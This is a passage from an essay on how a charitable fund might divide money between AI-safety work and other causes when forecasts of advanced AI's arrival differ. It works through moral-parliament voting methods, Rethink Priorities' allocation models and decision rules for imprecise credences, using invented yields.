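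The analogy creates a difficulty for a fund that uses buckets for values and averaging for facts. In an example from MacAskill and Ord, Sophie is deciding whether to eat chicken, which she thinks would be wrong if chickens were persons. She isn't sure whether they are, and she can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences would make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, it might be very valuable for her to find out which kind she had before ordering. MacAskill and Ord find this bizarre. The arrival date of AI is clearly a factual question, but many of the worldviews that funders use mix facts and morality, as Sophie's doubt might.

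Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) gives a reason to treat moral uncertainty differently from uncertainty about facts. A rule is fanatical if a tiny chance of an enormous payoff can control the decision. Plant first imagines a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a one in a million chance of saving a billion. Taking the chance saves 1,000 lives on average, and Plant doesn't think it would be a mistake. In the second case, the alternative to saving a life is to convert someone to a religion that regards saving a soul as equivalent to saving a billion lives, and you give the religion a one in a million chance of being true. The arithmetic is the same, but Plant thinks it would be a mistake to choose the conversion over saving the life. Proportional shares avoid this fanatical result, because the religion would control only a millionth of your resources.

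The religious case is partly factual, however. People who agree about how bad damnation would be could still disagree about whether conversion saves anyone's soul. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's main example of fanaticism has the same problem. They imagine someone who devotes almost everything to reducing insect suffering because about 10^19 insects are alive, although she is almost sure that insects feel nothing.

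Plant adds that most people seem to find fanaticism troubling for factual uncertainty too. Even if they are right, this would give little support to timeline buckets, because the budget isn't being determined by a tiny probability. Even Erdil gives a research explosion at least a 10% chance.

### Worldviews that mix facts with values

Coefficient Giving's worldviews include factual beliefs as well as values, so an argument for dividing money between values does not automatically justify dividing it between factual beliefs.

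Chappell (2024), in *EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking*, supports Open Philanthropy's practice but would draw its buckets differently. People often describe the choice between animals, poor people and future generations as a moral question about whether other species or people who do not yet exist matter. Chappell does not find those questions especially uncertain. He proposes buckets for reducing suffering, for reliably increasing what humanity can do, and for long shots with a very high potential impact. Which looks best depends on how far to trust explicit estimates of expected value, and on how the total benefits of improving human lives compare with those of simply reducing suffering. Chappell calls these questions "largely empirical" and thinks it more reasonable to be uncertain about them than about the moral ones.

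Under this scheme, AI work and pandemic work might belong in different buckets. Chappell suggests separating moderately speculative causes from extremely speculative ones, and describes pandemic preparedness as far more robust than work on AI risk but lower in expected value. That separation would protect pandemic funding from an uncertain estimate of what AI work achieves, but it would not set aside money for the view that AI will arrive late.

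Commenters on the post doubted that the new buckets would leave existing programmes mostly unchanged, as Chappell intended. One argued that a fund for increasing humanity's capacities would stop prioritising people in extreme poverty, and would have to either care less about infant mortality or try to raise birth rates. Chappell replied that saving infants is a very cheap way to increase human capacity. Another commenter objected that many donors value saving a human life for its own sake, which none of the three buckets captures. A fund that defines its buckets by factual questions can easily lose track of the differences in values that were its original reason for using buckets.

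When a worldview mixes values with factual beliefs, one way to separate them is to ask whether people would still disagree if they shared the same values. Suppose two grantmakers agree about whose lives count and how much, but disagree about pandemic funding because one expects advanced AI by 2029 and the other expects it in the 2050s. Their dispute is factual, so the fund can average over their dates. The case for separate budgets applies if they would disagree even with identical forecasts, because one cares mainly about people alive today and the other cares just as much about future generations.

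A fund with both kinds of disagreement can split its money between moral views, then average over arrival dates within each bucket. Suppose it gives half its money to each of those two moral views. It can spend the bucket for people alive today on malaria nets or on AI work, which counts here because an AI takeover could kill people now alive. In that bucket's own units (again invented), nets yield 5 per dollar whenever AI arrives, and AI work yields 8 in the short world and 1 in the long one. If the fund gives the short world a 50% chance, AI work averages 4.5, so the fund spends the bucket on nets. At 60%, AI work averages 5.2, so the fund spends it on AI work instead. New evidence about dates can change how the fund spends the bucket, but not the bucket's size.

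The result is different if the fund ties each date to a set of values. It might create one bucket for people who expect AI soon and care most about future generations, and another for people who expect it late and care most about the living. Money in the second bucket would go to nets no matter how strong the evidence for early AI became. Neither bucket would represent a donor who cared most about the living and expected AI soon, though that donor would have good reason to fund AI safety.

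Estimates of what each kind of work achieves can also contain hidden value judgments. Two people might both expect AI to replace humanity in 2030 but disagree about whether that would be a tragedy. They would need different estimates of how much good AI work does, and averaging their forecasts would not resolve that disagreement.

Some disputes between people who share the same values are still not ordinary disagreements about facts. A sceptic may share a colleague's values but refuse to put a probability on advanced AI arriving by 2030, because they think the evidence cannot support one. Theories of moral bargaining don't justify giving the sceptic a separate budget, since the two have no conflict of values to settle. The sceptic would instead have to show that the forecasts are too poor to average.

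## What do moral-parliament tools recommend for catastrophic-risk budgets?

People can average their forecasts if they share the same values, but may prefer to bargain if they don't. Software can now do both calculations, so a fund can enter its beliefs and compare the resulting budgets. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, built one such program, the Moral Parliament Tool. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) proposes the idea behind it, which is that someone unsure about morality should do what a parliament would choose if each moral theory had delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it.

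### From moral views to budget shares

A user of the tool first chooses some worldviews, each of which is a set of weights between 0 and 1. Some weights set how much humans, other mammals and birds, fish and invertebrates matter, and whether future people count as much as people alive today. Others set the relative importance of creating good things and preventing bad ones, and of pleasure and justice. A further setting covers attitudes to risk. The preset Kantian worldview, for instance, gives full weight to humans and none to animals, values justice rather than pleasure, and is strongly risk-averse.

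The user then chooses from 19 imaginary projects. A project's "scale" is the good it would do if it succeeded and someone valued all of its effects. Each project also has a breakdown of who benefits, and probabilities that it achieves nothing, backfires or does far better than expected.

The tool multiplies the two sets of numbers together. Suppose a pandemic project has a scale of 100. Humans get 90% of the benefits and other mammals and birds get 10%, while 20% of the benefits go to those alive today and 80% to those born later. A worldview that gives full weight to humans and half weight to other mammals and birds counts 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95 of the benefits. If it also gives full weight to those alive today and a quarter weight to those born later, the share counted by generation is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Leaving the other settings aside, the project is worth 100 × 0.95 × 0.4 = 38 under this worldview.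 It would be worth 19 if the worldview gave no weight to future generations.

Finally, the user gives each worldview a number of delegates. Someone split evenly between two worldviews might seat ten for each. The user also picks one of eight methods for turning the delegates' scores into a budget. The table gives rough versions of the definitions by Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues in *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*. Its last column shows the results for a parliament that Rethink Priorities modelled on the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good.

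| Method | How it chooses | Result for the effective altruism parliament |
|---|---|---|
| My Favorite Theory | Follows the worldview with the most delegates | Catastrophic-risk projects |
| Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness | Averages the scores, weighted by seats | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Eliminates the weakest project until one has a majority | Shrimp welfare only |
| Borda voting | Gives projects points for their place in each ranking | Not reported |
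| Approval voting | Picks the split that most delegates find good enough | A broad mix, with little for global health |
| Moral Marketplace | Gives each worldview its share of the money to spend | A very broad mix |
| Nash bargaining | Starts from those shares and allows deals | Much the same as the marketplace |
| Maximin | Does the best it can for the least satisfied worldview | Not reported |

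### How much goes to catastrophic risks

Rethink Priorities based that parliament's seats on a 2019 survey in which about two thirds of respondents identified as utilitarians, so utilitarians got two thirds of the seats. A quarter of those seats went to negative utilitarians, who want to reduce suffering but see no value in adding happiness. The delegates divided money among nine projects, three each for global health, animals and catastrophic risks. The catastrophic-risk projects dealt with AI, pandemics and public awareness of existential threats.

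With the same seats and projects, the catastrophic-risk share ranged from nothing under ranked-choice voting to most or all of the money under My Favorite Theory. Rethink Priorities later repeated the exercise with other sets of moral theories and found that the method of combining theories may matter more than the theories themselves, particularly for someone with low credence in each of many theories. Depending on the method, a funder with the same beliefs could give at least 75% of the money to global health, to animals or to catastrophic risks.

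The list of projects can matter just as much. In one test, all the delegates held consequentialist theories, which judge actions by their results. Adding a tenth project, on the worst pest-control practices, changed the Borda result substantially but the other methods' results only marginally.

These parliaments are better for comparing methods than for setting a real budget. The projects are hypothetical, and Rethink Priorities chose the projects' default scales partly so that each worldview would rank them in an intuitive order. If the output matches a fund's intuitions, it may just reflect the intuitions used to set those scales.

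Clatterbuck and colleagues also ran the tool on a local government's COVID-19 budget, giving six worldviews equal numbers of seats. Averaging put everything into vaccine research, which two of the worldviews strongly favoured. Maximin spread the money almost evenly over five projects. Only half the delegates approved of the split that won the approval vote, and My Favorite Theory produced no recommendation because no worldview had more seats than the others.

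Rethink Priorities has since built a model that scores real grantmaking funds. It uses the model to allocate its Cross-Cause Fund, which opened in May 2026, and to run the Donor Compass, a quiz that turns a donor's beliefs into a suggested budget. Its *How the Donor Compass model works* gives exact budget shares for several examples. These mainly contrast a risk-neutral worldview, which takes expected values at face value, with an "upside-sceptical" one, which discounts the most optimistic simulations. The upside-sceptical worldview gives full weight to outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile, 1% of normal weight to those at the 99th, and none to those above the 99.9th.

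| Budget | Worldviews | Method | Catastrophic risks | GiveWell | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | Risk-neutral only | None needed | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| $10m | Sceptical only | None needed | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| $10m | 80% sceptical, 20% risk-neutral | Proportional shares | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| $10m | 80% sceptical, 20% risk-neutral | Averaging | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| $100m | 30% sceptical, 70% risk-neutral | Proportional shares | 70% | 30% | 0% |
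| $100m | 45% risk-neutral, 15% sceptical, 40% sceptical and pro-animal | Proportional shares | 45% | 15% | 40% |

Under averaging, the risk-neutral view determines where the whole $10 million goes with only 20% of the credence, because its scores are so large. The biosecurity fund scores about 10^31 on that view, since preventing extinction would save all future generations, while GiveWell scores about 20,000. On the sceptical view, the biosecurity fund scores about minus 5 × 10^29, because its outcomes are slightly harmful on balance once the best ones are discounted. With these figures, averaging would send everything to biosecurity if the risk-neutral view had more than about 4.4% of the credence, and everything to GiveWell if it had less.

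None of the catastrophic-risk money in these examples goes to AI. Under the risk-neutral view, the AI fund scores about a tenth as high as the biosecurity fund, so even in the $100 million budgets, this money is split between biosecurity and nuclear risk. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* warns that nobody knows how to divide total extinction risk among AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons, and that small changes in those shares can move a large part of the budget. A donor who sees AI as the main danger would probably want to change those shares before choosing a voting rule.

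### Where factual beliefs enter

The Moral Parliament Tool is meant for normative uncertainty, which covers moral theories, values and attitudes to risk. Its designers accept that a worldview can include factual beliefs, such as where the future is heading, but the tool stores those beliefs in the projects. A user who expected AI to arrive late would enter a larger scale for the vaccine factories, and every delegate would have to use that number.

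Clatterbuck and colleagues defend this separation of values from facts because people's opinions about a policy depend on both, and people may not know the facts well. If delegates voted according to those opinions, the budget could rest on factual mistakes that people themselves would want corrected. In their healthcare version, participants supply the values and experts judge what each project would achieve.

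The outcome can still depend on empirical estimates. Rethink Priorities tested this on the public-awareness project, which did poorly under averaging, Nash bargaining and approval voting when every worldview had equal seats. When it increased the project's scale tenfold, averaging and bargaining favoured the project, but approval voting still did not. The project's score under a worldview that cares only about people alive today did not change. In the running example, the arrival date alone changes the yield of AI work fivefold.

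The newer model has handled AI in two different ways. Rethink Priorities explained that, at launch, each worldview could have its own "AI-risk discount". A worldview that gave 30% weight to a near-term AI catastrophe would cut the score of every fund outside AI by 30%. This is close to giving each timeline camp its own seat, because two worldviews with the same values could disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is and each control part of the budget.

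But the discount was a poor substitute for a timeline. Someone who expected AI to arrive early and safely would set it to zero, even if AI would make the vaccine factories obsolete. The discount also left the AI fund's score unchanged, even though AI work is most neglected if AI arrives early. With the walkthrough's figures, the AI fund would have received nothing under a risk-neutral worldview unless the discount exceeded 90%.

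In the current version, each fund has a multiplier for the effects of transformative AI. A value below 1 means AI developments will probably make the fund less cost-effective, and a value above 1 means the opposite. The model handles the chance of extinction separately. According to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, the Cross-Cause Fund uses the same multipliers for every worldview.

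A single multiplier can average over arrival dates. In the running example, AI work yields 2 units per dollar in the long world and other work yields 4. Multipliers of 3 and 0.625 turn these into 6 and 2.5, which are the averages at 50/50 odds. The Cross-Cause Fund therefore comes close to the two-level arrangement from the previous section, with bargaining over values and averaging over dates. The separation is incomplete because its worldviews can still differ on some partly factual questions, such as how quickly a fund's effects fade and how likely shrimp are to be sentient.

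Whoever sets the multipliers has a lot of influence. A reader of the launch announcement worried that a model with perhaps hundreds of subjective choices would reflect its researchers' backgrounds, particularly in animal welfare. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities replied that the inputs are public, so critics can point to the ones they think are wrong. Donors who disagree about AI can enter their own assumptions in the Donor Compass. Anyone giving more than $500,000 to the shared fund can submit the resulting split as a preference, while smaller donations follow the fund's own split.

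### Seating the timeline camps

Nobody appears to have published a parliament with seats for different AI timelines. Users could build one with the customisable version of the tool, which lets them add worldviews, projects and new questions in a spreadsheet. The closest precedent is a parliament about how to build the effective altruism movement, where delegates disagree about strategy as well as values. Rethink Priorities presents that parliament only as a template and does not endorse some of its main settings.

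The running example fits the spreadsheet easily. The user adds a question about which world a benefit occurs in, answered "short" or "long". AI work gets a scale of 12, with 10/12 of its benefits in the short world and 2/12 in the long one. Other work gets a scale of 5, with 1/5 in the short world and 4/5 in the long one. The short camp gives the short world a weight of 1 and the long world 0, and the long camp does the reverse. Multiplying these numbers gives the same yields as the original example. AI work yields 10 and other work yields 1 for the short camp, and they yield 2 and 4 for the long camp.

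With equal seats, constant returns and $100 million, the methods give these results:

| Method | AI work | Other work | Expected good (million units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $100m | $0 | 600 |
| Proportional shares | $50m | $50m | 425 |
| Majority vote, with a coin toss to break the tie | All or nothing | All or nothing | 425 on average |
| Approval voting, with a 60% threshold | $56m to $80m | $20m to $44m | 444 to 530 |
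| Maximin | $27m | $73m | 345 |

Expected value and proportional shares give the same answers as before. Under a majority vote, each camp backs its favourite and neither wins. A coin toss then decides, producing 600 million expected units if AI work wins and 250 million if other work does. The average is 425 million, the same as with separate budgets, but the whole fund goes to one kind of work.

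One extra seat would break the tie, but it would also give the winning side the whole budget. If the fund's credence in the short world were 40%, a majority vote would put everything into other work, which would be worth 2.8 units per dollar on average, compared with 5.2 for AI work. The fund would then do 46% less good in expectation than it could have.

Under approval voting, suppose each camp accepts any split that it expects to do at least 60% as much good as its favourite. The short camp then accepts any split with at least $56 million for AI work, and the long camp accepts any with at most $80 million, so both accept anything between those amounts. If the threshold is 70%, no split is acceptable to both. The camps' beliefs don't determine which threshold the fund should use.

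Under maximin, the fund chooses the split that produces the same amount in either world, about 345 million units. It would choose that split even if it thought the long world had only a 1% chance, because maximin doesn't take into account how many seats each camp has.

Under the Borda method, adding a project that neither camp ranks first can change which project wins. Suppose the short camp has 11 seats and the long camp has 10. With two options, a delegate's first choice gets one point and the second gets none, so AI work beats pandemic work by 11 to 10. Then a slightly worse version of the pandemic work is added, and both camps rank it just below the original. First choices now get two points, second choices get one and third choices get none. AI work gets 22 points, all from the short camp. The original pandemic work gets 11 points from the short camp and 20 from the long camp, so it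 wins with 31 and receives the entire $100 million that would have gone to AI work.

Voting can also eliminate the best option. The compromise project from the earlier example yields 9 units in the short world and 3.5 in the long one, more on average than either kind of work. It is each camp's second choice, so ranked-choice voting eliminates it first. Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Under that lottery, the short camp would expect 5.5 units per dollar by its own forecast, and the long camp 3. Both would do better with the compromise project, so they have a reason to agree on it before the vote.

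A more basic problem with seating timeline camps is that the result can depend on whether the uncertainty lies between delegates or within each one. The fund could replace the two camps with delegates who each give both worlds a weight of one half, and the parliament as a whole would represent the same uncertainty. But every delegate would then score AI work at 6 and other work at 2.5, and all the methods in the table would put the full $100 million into AI work, though approval voting would also accept some smaller amounts. This change makes no difference under expected value, but it moves $50 million under proportional shares. Real forecasters spread their probability over many dates, so they are closer to the delegates with mixed weights.

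A fund unsure which method to use could follow the Cross-Cause Fund, which runs six methods and averages their budgets, weighted by its credence in each. Rethink Priorities advises against giving any single method more than half the credence. If the fund split its credence equally between expected value and proportional shares, the two timeline camps would end up with $75 million for AI work and $25 million for other work, worth 512.5 million expected units. That is a sensible compromise if the fund is unsure how to handle a conflict of values. If the camps have the same values, the fund loses 87.5 million expected units by giving weight to a method designed for such conflicts.

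The fund could instead reserve the seats for moral views and run the model several times with different AI multipliers, one set for each forecast it takes seriously. If biosecurity got about the same share every time, the fund would not need to decide which forecast is right. If the share changed a lot, the fund would still have to choose its multipliers, and leaving the facts to experts would not be enough, because they disagree.

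## Are timeline forecasts too unreliable to average?

Most of the calculations so far started from a single probability for the short world, usually 50%. A sceptic can object to that starting point because transformative AI has never arrived before, so nobody can count how often it comes early. Erdil's estimate is 10–20% and Kokotajlo's is more than 50%, for the same event over the same three years. If the evidence doesn't favour 50% over 30% or 70%, then the average yield of 6 units per dollar for AI work is more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies. On this view, averaging suits ordinary facts, which data can narrow down to a usable number, but the arrival date of AI is not yet one of them.

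The claim that timeline forecasts are too unreliable to average is the best argument for treating timelines differently, because it doesn't depend on a conflict of values. Researchers who advise on long-term policy call uncertainty this severe "deep uncertainty". *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) cites a definition from an encyclopedia of operations research, in which people either can list several plausible futures but can't rank them by likelihood, or know only that they don't know.

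### Replacing one credence with a range

Philosophers often represent deep uncertainty with imprecise credences. A person has a set of probabilities for each claim, all of which the evidence allows, instead of a single probability. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Your credence that the next ball is red should be one third, but your credence that it is black could be anything from zero to two thirds.

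Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black is consistent with both choices, because the first requires it to be below one third and the second requires it to be above. These people seem to dislike not knowing the odds, which is different from disliking a gamble whose odds they know.

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) applies imprecise credences to charity. Malaria nets save children, but they also change the size of later populations, which could rise or fall, and a larger population could help or harm humanity's chances of survival. Even a tiny change in extinction risk could matter more than the lives the nets save directly. Mogensen thinks that assigning a precise probability to each of these effects would greatly overstate how much anyone knows.

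Suppose the fund in the running example follows this advice and says only that its credence in the short world is between 10% and 90%. That range includes the break-even point under constant returns, which is 2/11, or about 18%.

| Credence in the short world | All $100m to AI work | All $100m to other work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 280m units | 370m units |
| 90% | 920m units | 130m units |

The option with the highest expected value depends on which part of the range the fund uses, so the fund can no longer choose by expected value and needs another rule.

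### A rule that permits almost everything

Under the maximality rule, which Mogensen considers too plausible to rule out, the fund should prefer one option to another only if the first has the higher expected value at every credence in the range. An option is permissible if no alternative beats it at every credence.

In the example, each extra dollar for AI work loses value at a probability of 10% and gains value at 90%. Which of any two splits is better therefore depends on which probability in the range is used, so the fund may choose any split. A little more evidence wouldn't change this. If new forecasts moved the range to 12–92%, it would still include the break-even point of 18%, and every split would still be permissible.

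Maximality can be more useful when the fund has better options. The compromise project from earlier yields 9 units per dollar in the short world and 3.5 in the long one. It beats other work whenever the credence in the short world is above about 6%, which is true throughout the range, so maximality rules out spending on other work while the project can still use the money. AI work beats the project only when that credence is above 60%, a threshold inside the range, so the fund may still divide its money between those two as it likes.

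Mogensen describes a weakness of maximality that matters to anyone who approves grants one at a time. Suppose a person is offered two bets on a claim whose probability lies between 10% and 90%. The first pays $15 if the claim is false and costs $10 if it is true, and the second does the reverse. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5. But each bet alone might be good or bad in expectation, so maximality allows the person to decline the first and then the second. For the same reason, a fund should judge grants for early and late AI together. Otherwise it could reject a grant that helps only if AI comes early, then one that helps only if it comes late, even though funding both would do good in either case.

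### Two rules that look for the worst case

A more demanding rule, worst-case expected value, scores each split by its lowest expected value anywhere in the range and picks the split with the highest score. Let x be the share of the budget that goes to AI work and p the credence in the short world. Each dollar of the budget then yields 1 + 9x units in the short world and 4 − 2x in the long one, so its expected yield is

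p(1 + 9x) + (1 − p)(4 − 2x) = 4 − 2x + p(11x − 3)

If x is above 3/11, the fund does better in the short world, so its expected value is lowest at p = 10%, where it equals 3.7 − 0.9x and falls as x grows. If x is below 3/11, the expected value is lowest at p = 90%, where it equals 1.3 + 7.9x and rises with x. The lowest expected value is therefore highest at x = 3/11, where the two lines meet. The fund puts about 27% into AI work and gets 345 million units in either world. This is the same split that maximin produced for the two timeline camps, because the rule removes all dependence on p.

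The other rule minimises regret, which is the difference between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. If the short world is real, the fund should have put everything into AI work at 10 units per dollar, so its regret is 10 − (1 + 9x) = 9(1 − x). If the long world is real, it should have put everything into other work at 4, so its regret is 4 − (4 − 2x) = 2x. The larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

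9(1 − x) = 2x, so x = 9/11

The fund puts about 82% into AI work, and its largest possible regret is 164 million units. Most of the money goes to AI work because the fund would lose far more by neglecting it in the short world than by wasting money on it in the long one. The fund could also use its 10–90% range for the probability of the short world and compare expected values at the two ends. If x is the share spent on AI work, the largest expected regret is then the larger of 7.9(1 − x), at 90%, and 0.9x, at 10%. The two are equal when x is about 90%.

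Both rules spread the money without giving any camp a budget, so a fund doesn't need buckets to hedge against a poor forecast. But given the same yields and doubts about the date, one rule gives AI work 27% of the money and the other gives it 82%. A fund that refuses to choose a probability still has to choose between the rules, and that choice matters just as much.

Mogensen finds the rule of choosing by worst-case expected value far too restrictive, since it requires everyone to act as if the most pessimistic estimate were correct. Such pessimism might be rationally permissible, but it is hard to see why it would be required. In some problems, following the rule even means paying to avoid free information.

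### Settling for good enough

Mogensen and Thorstad examine a third approach, robust satisficing, which is popular among analysts of deep uncertainty. These analysts run a computer model through many possible futures and look for a policy that performs acceptably in most of them. One study of carbon taxes and energy subsidies, for example, drew its futures from 1,611 combinations of assumptions. When credences are imprecise, the rule chooses the option whose expected value is satisfactory over the largest part of their range.

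The results depend on what counts as satisfactory. If the fund wants at least 300 million expected units, any split with between $22 million and $77 million for AI work achieves that at every credence from 10% to 90%. No split can guarantee more than 345 million across that range. If the fund wants 400 million, putting everything into AI work succeeds most often, at any credence from 25% upwards, which is 81% of the range.

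| Rule, with constant returns | AI work | Short world | Long world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at 50% | $100m | 1,000m units | 200m units |
| Maximality | Any amount | 100m to 1,000m | 200m to 400m |
| Worst-case expected value | $27m | 345m | 345m |
| Smallest regret across the two worlds | $82m | 836m | 236m |
| Smallest expected regret, 10–90% | $90m | 908m | 220m |
| Satisficing at 300m | $22m to $77m | 298m to 793m | 246m to 356m |
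| Satisficing at 400m | $100m | 1,000m | 200m |

Practitioners often define "satisfactory" as having little regret. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold, because regret depends on which options are available, so adding a new option can change which of the old ones is preferred. They also think a fixed threshold suits catastrophic risks better, because if the planet became uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret despite the catastrophe.

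Satisficing also has trouble avoiding the single probability it is meant to replace. To say that one option succeeds on 81% of the range, the fund has to measure the range, and counting every percentage point equally looks like treating every credence as equally likely to be right. In that case, the fund could simply have used the average of those credences, which is 50%. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that if the right response to poor evidence is the whole range, its members are not rival guesses at one correct credence, so measuring the range doesn't assign probabilities to them. They are unsure how many people this will persuade, since practitioners themselves often call the probabilities "unknown", as though a correct one existed.

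### Who sets the ends of the range?

A range can be as arbitrary as a single number. Under worst-case expected value, the fund puts 27% of its budget into AI work if its range starts at 17%, and all of it if the range starts at 19%. The top of the range makes no difference as long as it is above 18%. If a fund adopted this rule to avoid having its whole budget depend on a few percentage points, most of the budget would still depend on them.

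*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* gives a reason to distrust any rule that relies on the ends of the range. Probabilities become gradually less plausible toward the ends, with no sharp line between those the evidence allows and those it rules out. Including the most extreme probabilities is therefore the most arbitrary choice, yet they decide the outcome under maximality and worst-case expected value.

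Diminishing returns make the problem much smaller. Under the logarithmic returns used earlier, the best share for AI work is 43% at a credence of 10% and 88% at a credence of 90%. Maximality now rules out every share outside those limits. Worst-case expected value gives no clear answer here, because it compares levels of good between worlds and a logarithmic scale has no natural zero. Minimising the largest expected regret over that range of credences gives AI work about 69%, almost the same as the 71% that averaging gives at 50/50. For a fund that accepts these returns, treating its credence as imprecise rather than precise might move only two million dollars.

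Under some conditions, worst-case reasoning leads to equal shares. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarises a result by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal about an investor who has a best guess about the returns on several assets but also considers every distribution within a certain distance of it. As that distance grows without limit, the investor who wants the best worst case should divide the money equally. The proof assumes some aversion to risk and equally deep doubt about every asset. A fund in the running example has much less to doubt, since it knows what each kind of work yields in each world and lacks only the odds. If it were equally ignorant about whether the grants work at all, an even split would be easier to defend, but because of its ignorance about grants rather than about AI timelines.

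### What a simulation can justify

Karthik Tadepalli used statistical decision theory to ask when a donor should support several causes. In his model, a donor divides money between two causes without knowing how much good a dollar does in either. Tadepalli assumed constant returns to see whether anything other than diminishing returns could justify splitting the money.

A donor who averages will again put everything into one cause because, as *Pragmatic bayesian diversification of giving* notes, a linear objective always has its maximum at one of the extremes. A donor who minimises the largest possible loss relative to the best choice splits the money instead. If either cause might turn out to be worthless, the shares are proportional to the most good each could do per dollar. If that is 10 units for AI work and 4 for other work, AI work gets 10/14 of the money, or 71%. Tadepalli admits that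 these upper limits have to be chosen arbitrarily, since real probability distributions seldom have one.

Tadepalli then simulated a donor who is averse to risk and compared three simpler rules with that donor's best split:

- put everything into the cause with the higher average value
- divide the money in proportion to a high estimate of each cause's value, its 95th percentile
- divide the money in proportion to each cause's average value

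The simulation drew the values of the causes 1,000 times to find the best split, then repeated this 1,000 times with different distributions. The all-in rule came closest to the best split most often, but its misses were large. It had the highest mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, and dividing in proportion to average value had the lowest.

These rankings depended on the settings. With much weaker risk aversion, the all-in rule had the lowest error. When Tadepalli used the 80th percentile as the high estimate, the second rule did much better than the other two.

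In the running example, the proportional rule gives AI work 6/8.5 of the money, or 71%. The averaging fund chose the same split under logarithmic returns, so a fund could adopt it without doubting averaging. Equal timeline buckets would give AI work only half.

A reader objected that the model explains why someone might diversify without showing that they should. An economist can explain why people buy lottery tickets by assuming they enjoy risk, but the tickets are still a bad investment. The simulation has this problem because it scores each rule by its distance from the split a risk-averse donor wants. It cannot show that spreading money does more good in expectation, since the all-in rule wins that comparison by definition. Tadepalli replied that the post wasn't meant as a defence of risk aversion, and doubted that people who diversify in practice put much weight on tight philosophical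 arguments for it.

### Distrusting the calculation itself

A fund might accept that perfect reasoners should average, but doubt that its own staff can do it well. Chappell, who has also proposed redrawing Open Philanthropy's buckets, argued in 2026 that averaging makes the whole budget depend on one central calculation, so a single mistake can misdirect all of it. Chappell prefers worldview buckets, sized roughly by credibility, because a bad argument that the fund has taken seriously then affects only its own share of the budget.

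Chappell wants to avoid two opposite errors. One is accepting any conclusion whose argument you can't refute, which lets a cleverer arguer lead you anywhere. The other is never departing from convention, and people who made that error would have failed to recognize most of history's moral disasters. Giving unusual views some of the money, but not all of it, protects against both. Chappell claims only that people will find it hard to be confident in anything better, not that this division is the best possible.

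The argument applies to facts as well as values, so it could support timeline buckets even if everyone agreed about what matters. Suppose the fund believes the short world has a 50% chance, but a perfect reasoner with the same evidence would say 5%. With constant returns, spending everything on AI work then produces an expected 240 million units, while two equal buckets produce 312.5 million. If the perfect reasoner would instead say 90%, spending everything on AI work produces 920 million and the buckets produce 525 million. The buckets therefore gain 72.5 million units in the first case, where the fund overestimated the chance of the short world, and lose 395 million in the second, where it underestimated that chance.

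Mistakes near the break-even point also do less harm than the sudden switch suggests. If the fund estimates 20% when the right figure is 15%, it moves its entire budget to AI work and loses 35 million of 355 million units. A small error can reverse the order of the two kinds of work because their values are nearly equal there.

Buckets also rely on the doubtful number, so someone who distrusts the fund's 50% has the same reason to distrust a 50% budget share based on it. Changing the estimate shifts the shares less abruptly than it shifts an all-in budget, but with diminishing returns, averaging also responds fairly gradually. One reader replied similarly to Chappell that averaging with a good model of diminishing returns might be a better justification for spreading money than worldview buckets. Another thought that most donors are too small for returns to diminish noticeably. The first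 then asked why, in that case, grantmakers support so many projects within a single area.

Chappell partly concedes the point. He thinks the correct expected-value calculation probably supports some diversification, but that people's actual calculations could miss it. A fund could respond, without needing a timeline camp, by checking its assumptions about returns and limiting how far one estimate can move the budget in a year.

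### Does every choice imply a probability?

A Bayesian, who represents uncertainty with probabilities and updates them on evidence, would reply that the fund has to spend its money somehow, and its spending shows what it effectively believes. If it cares only about expected value and puts everything into AI work, it is acting as though the short world had at least an 18% chance. With logarithmic returns, an even split between AI work and other work also implies a probability of 18%. On this view, it would be better to state the probability openly so that colleagues can criticise it.

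The philosopher John Broome takes this line on climate change. He accepts that the evidence doesn't fix the probabilities, but advises policymakers to use their best guesses and maximise expected value. In a related account, *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis (2023) describes deep doubt as a fragile credence, meaning that a person can say 50% and still expect the number to move a long way after more thought or evidence.

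Mogensen and Thorstad explain that critics of best guesses worry that a policy that is best according to one guess may be terrible according to other probabilities that the evidence supports equally well. This fairly describes the all-in budget for a fund with constant returns. At a probability of 10%, that budget does 90 million units worse than the alternative, but at 90% it does 790 million units better. A rule based only on the first figure leaves out most of what the fund knows.

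DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, rejects the Bayesian reply, arguing that having to choose something doesn't show that the chooser has an impartial reason for the choice. A fund might pick AI work because its staff are good at it, without believing that AI work does more good overall. DiGiovanni also says the objection to precise numbers is that nothing justifies choosing one over many others, not merely that committing to one is uncomfortable.

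This criticism of the Bayesian reply is partly right. The fund put 82% into AI work to limit its regret, so its budget doesn't reveal a credence of 82% or any other figure. An observer can infer a probability from a choice only if they already know what the chooser is trying to maximise. The Bayesian can say that a fund needs a probability to maximise expected good, but can't prove from a fund's spending that the fund has one.

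DiGiovanni's full argument goes well beyond arrival dates. Its conclusion is that an impartial altruist is never justified in preferring one action to another, because people understand too little about the total consequences of any action across all of space and time. The debate continues. When DiGiovanni published this summary in June 2026, Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, offered $7,000 in prizes for responses and up to $50,000 more for an exceptional one. One entrant argued that DiGiovanni sets the standard too high, since a weak chess player can have a good reason for a move, such as defending the king, without knowing what a grandmaster would play.

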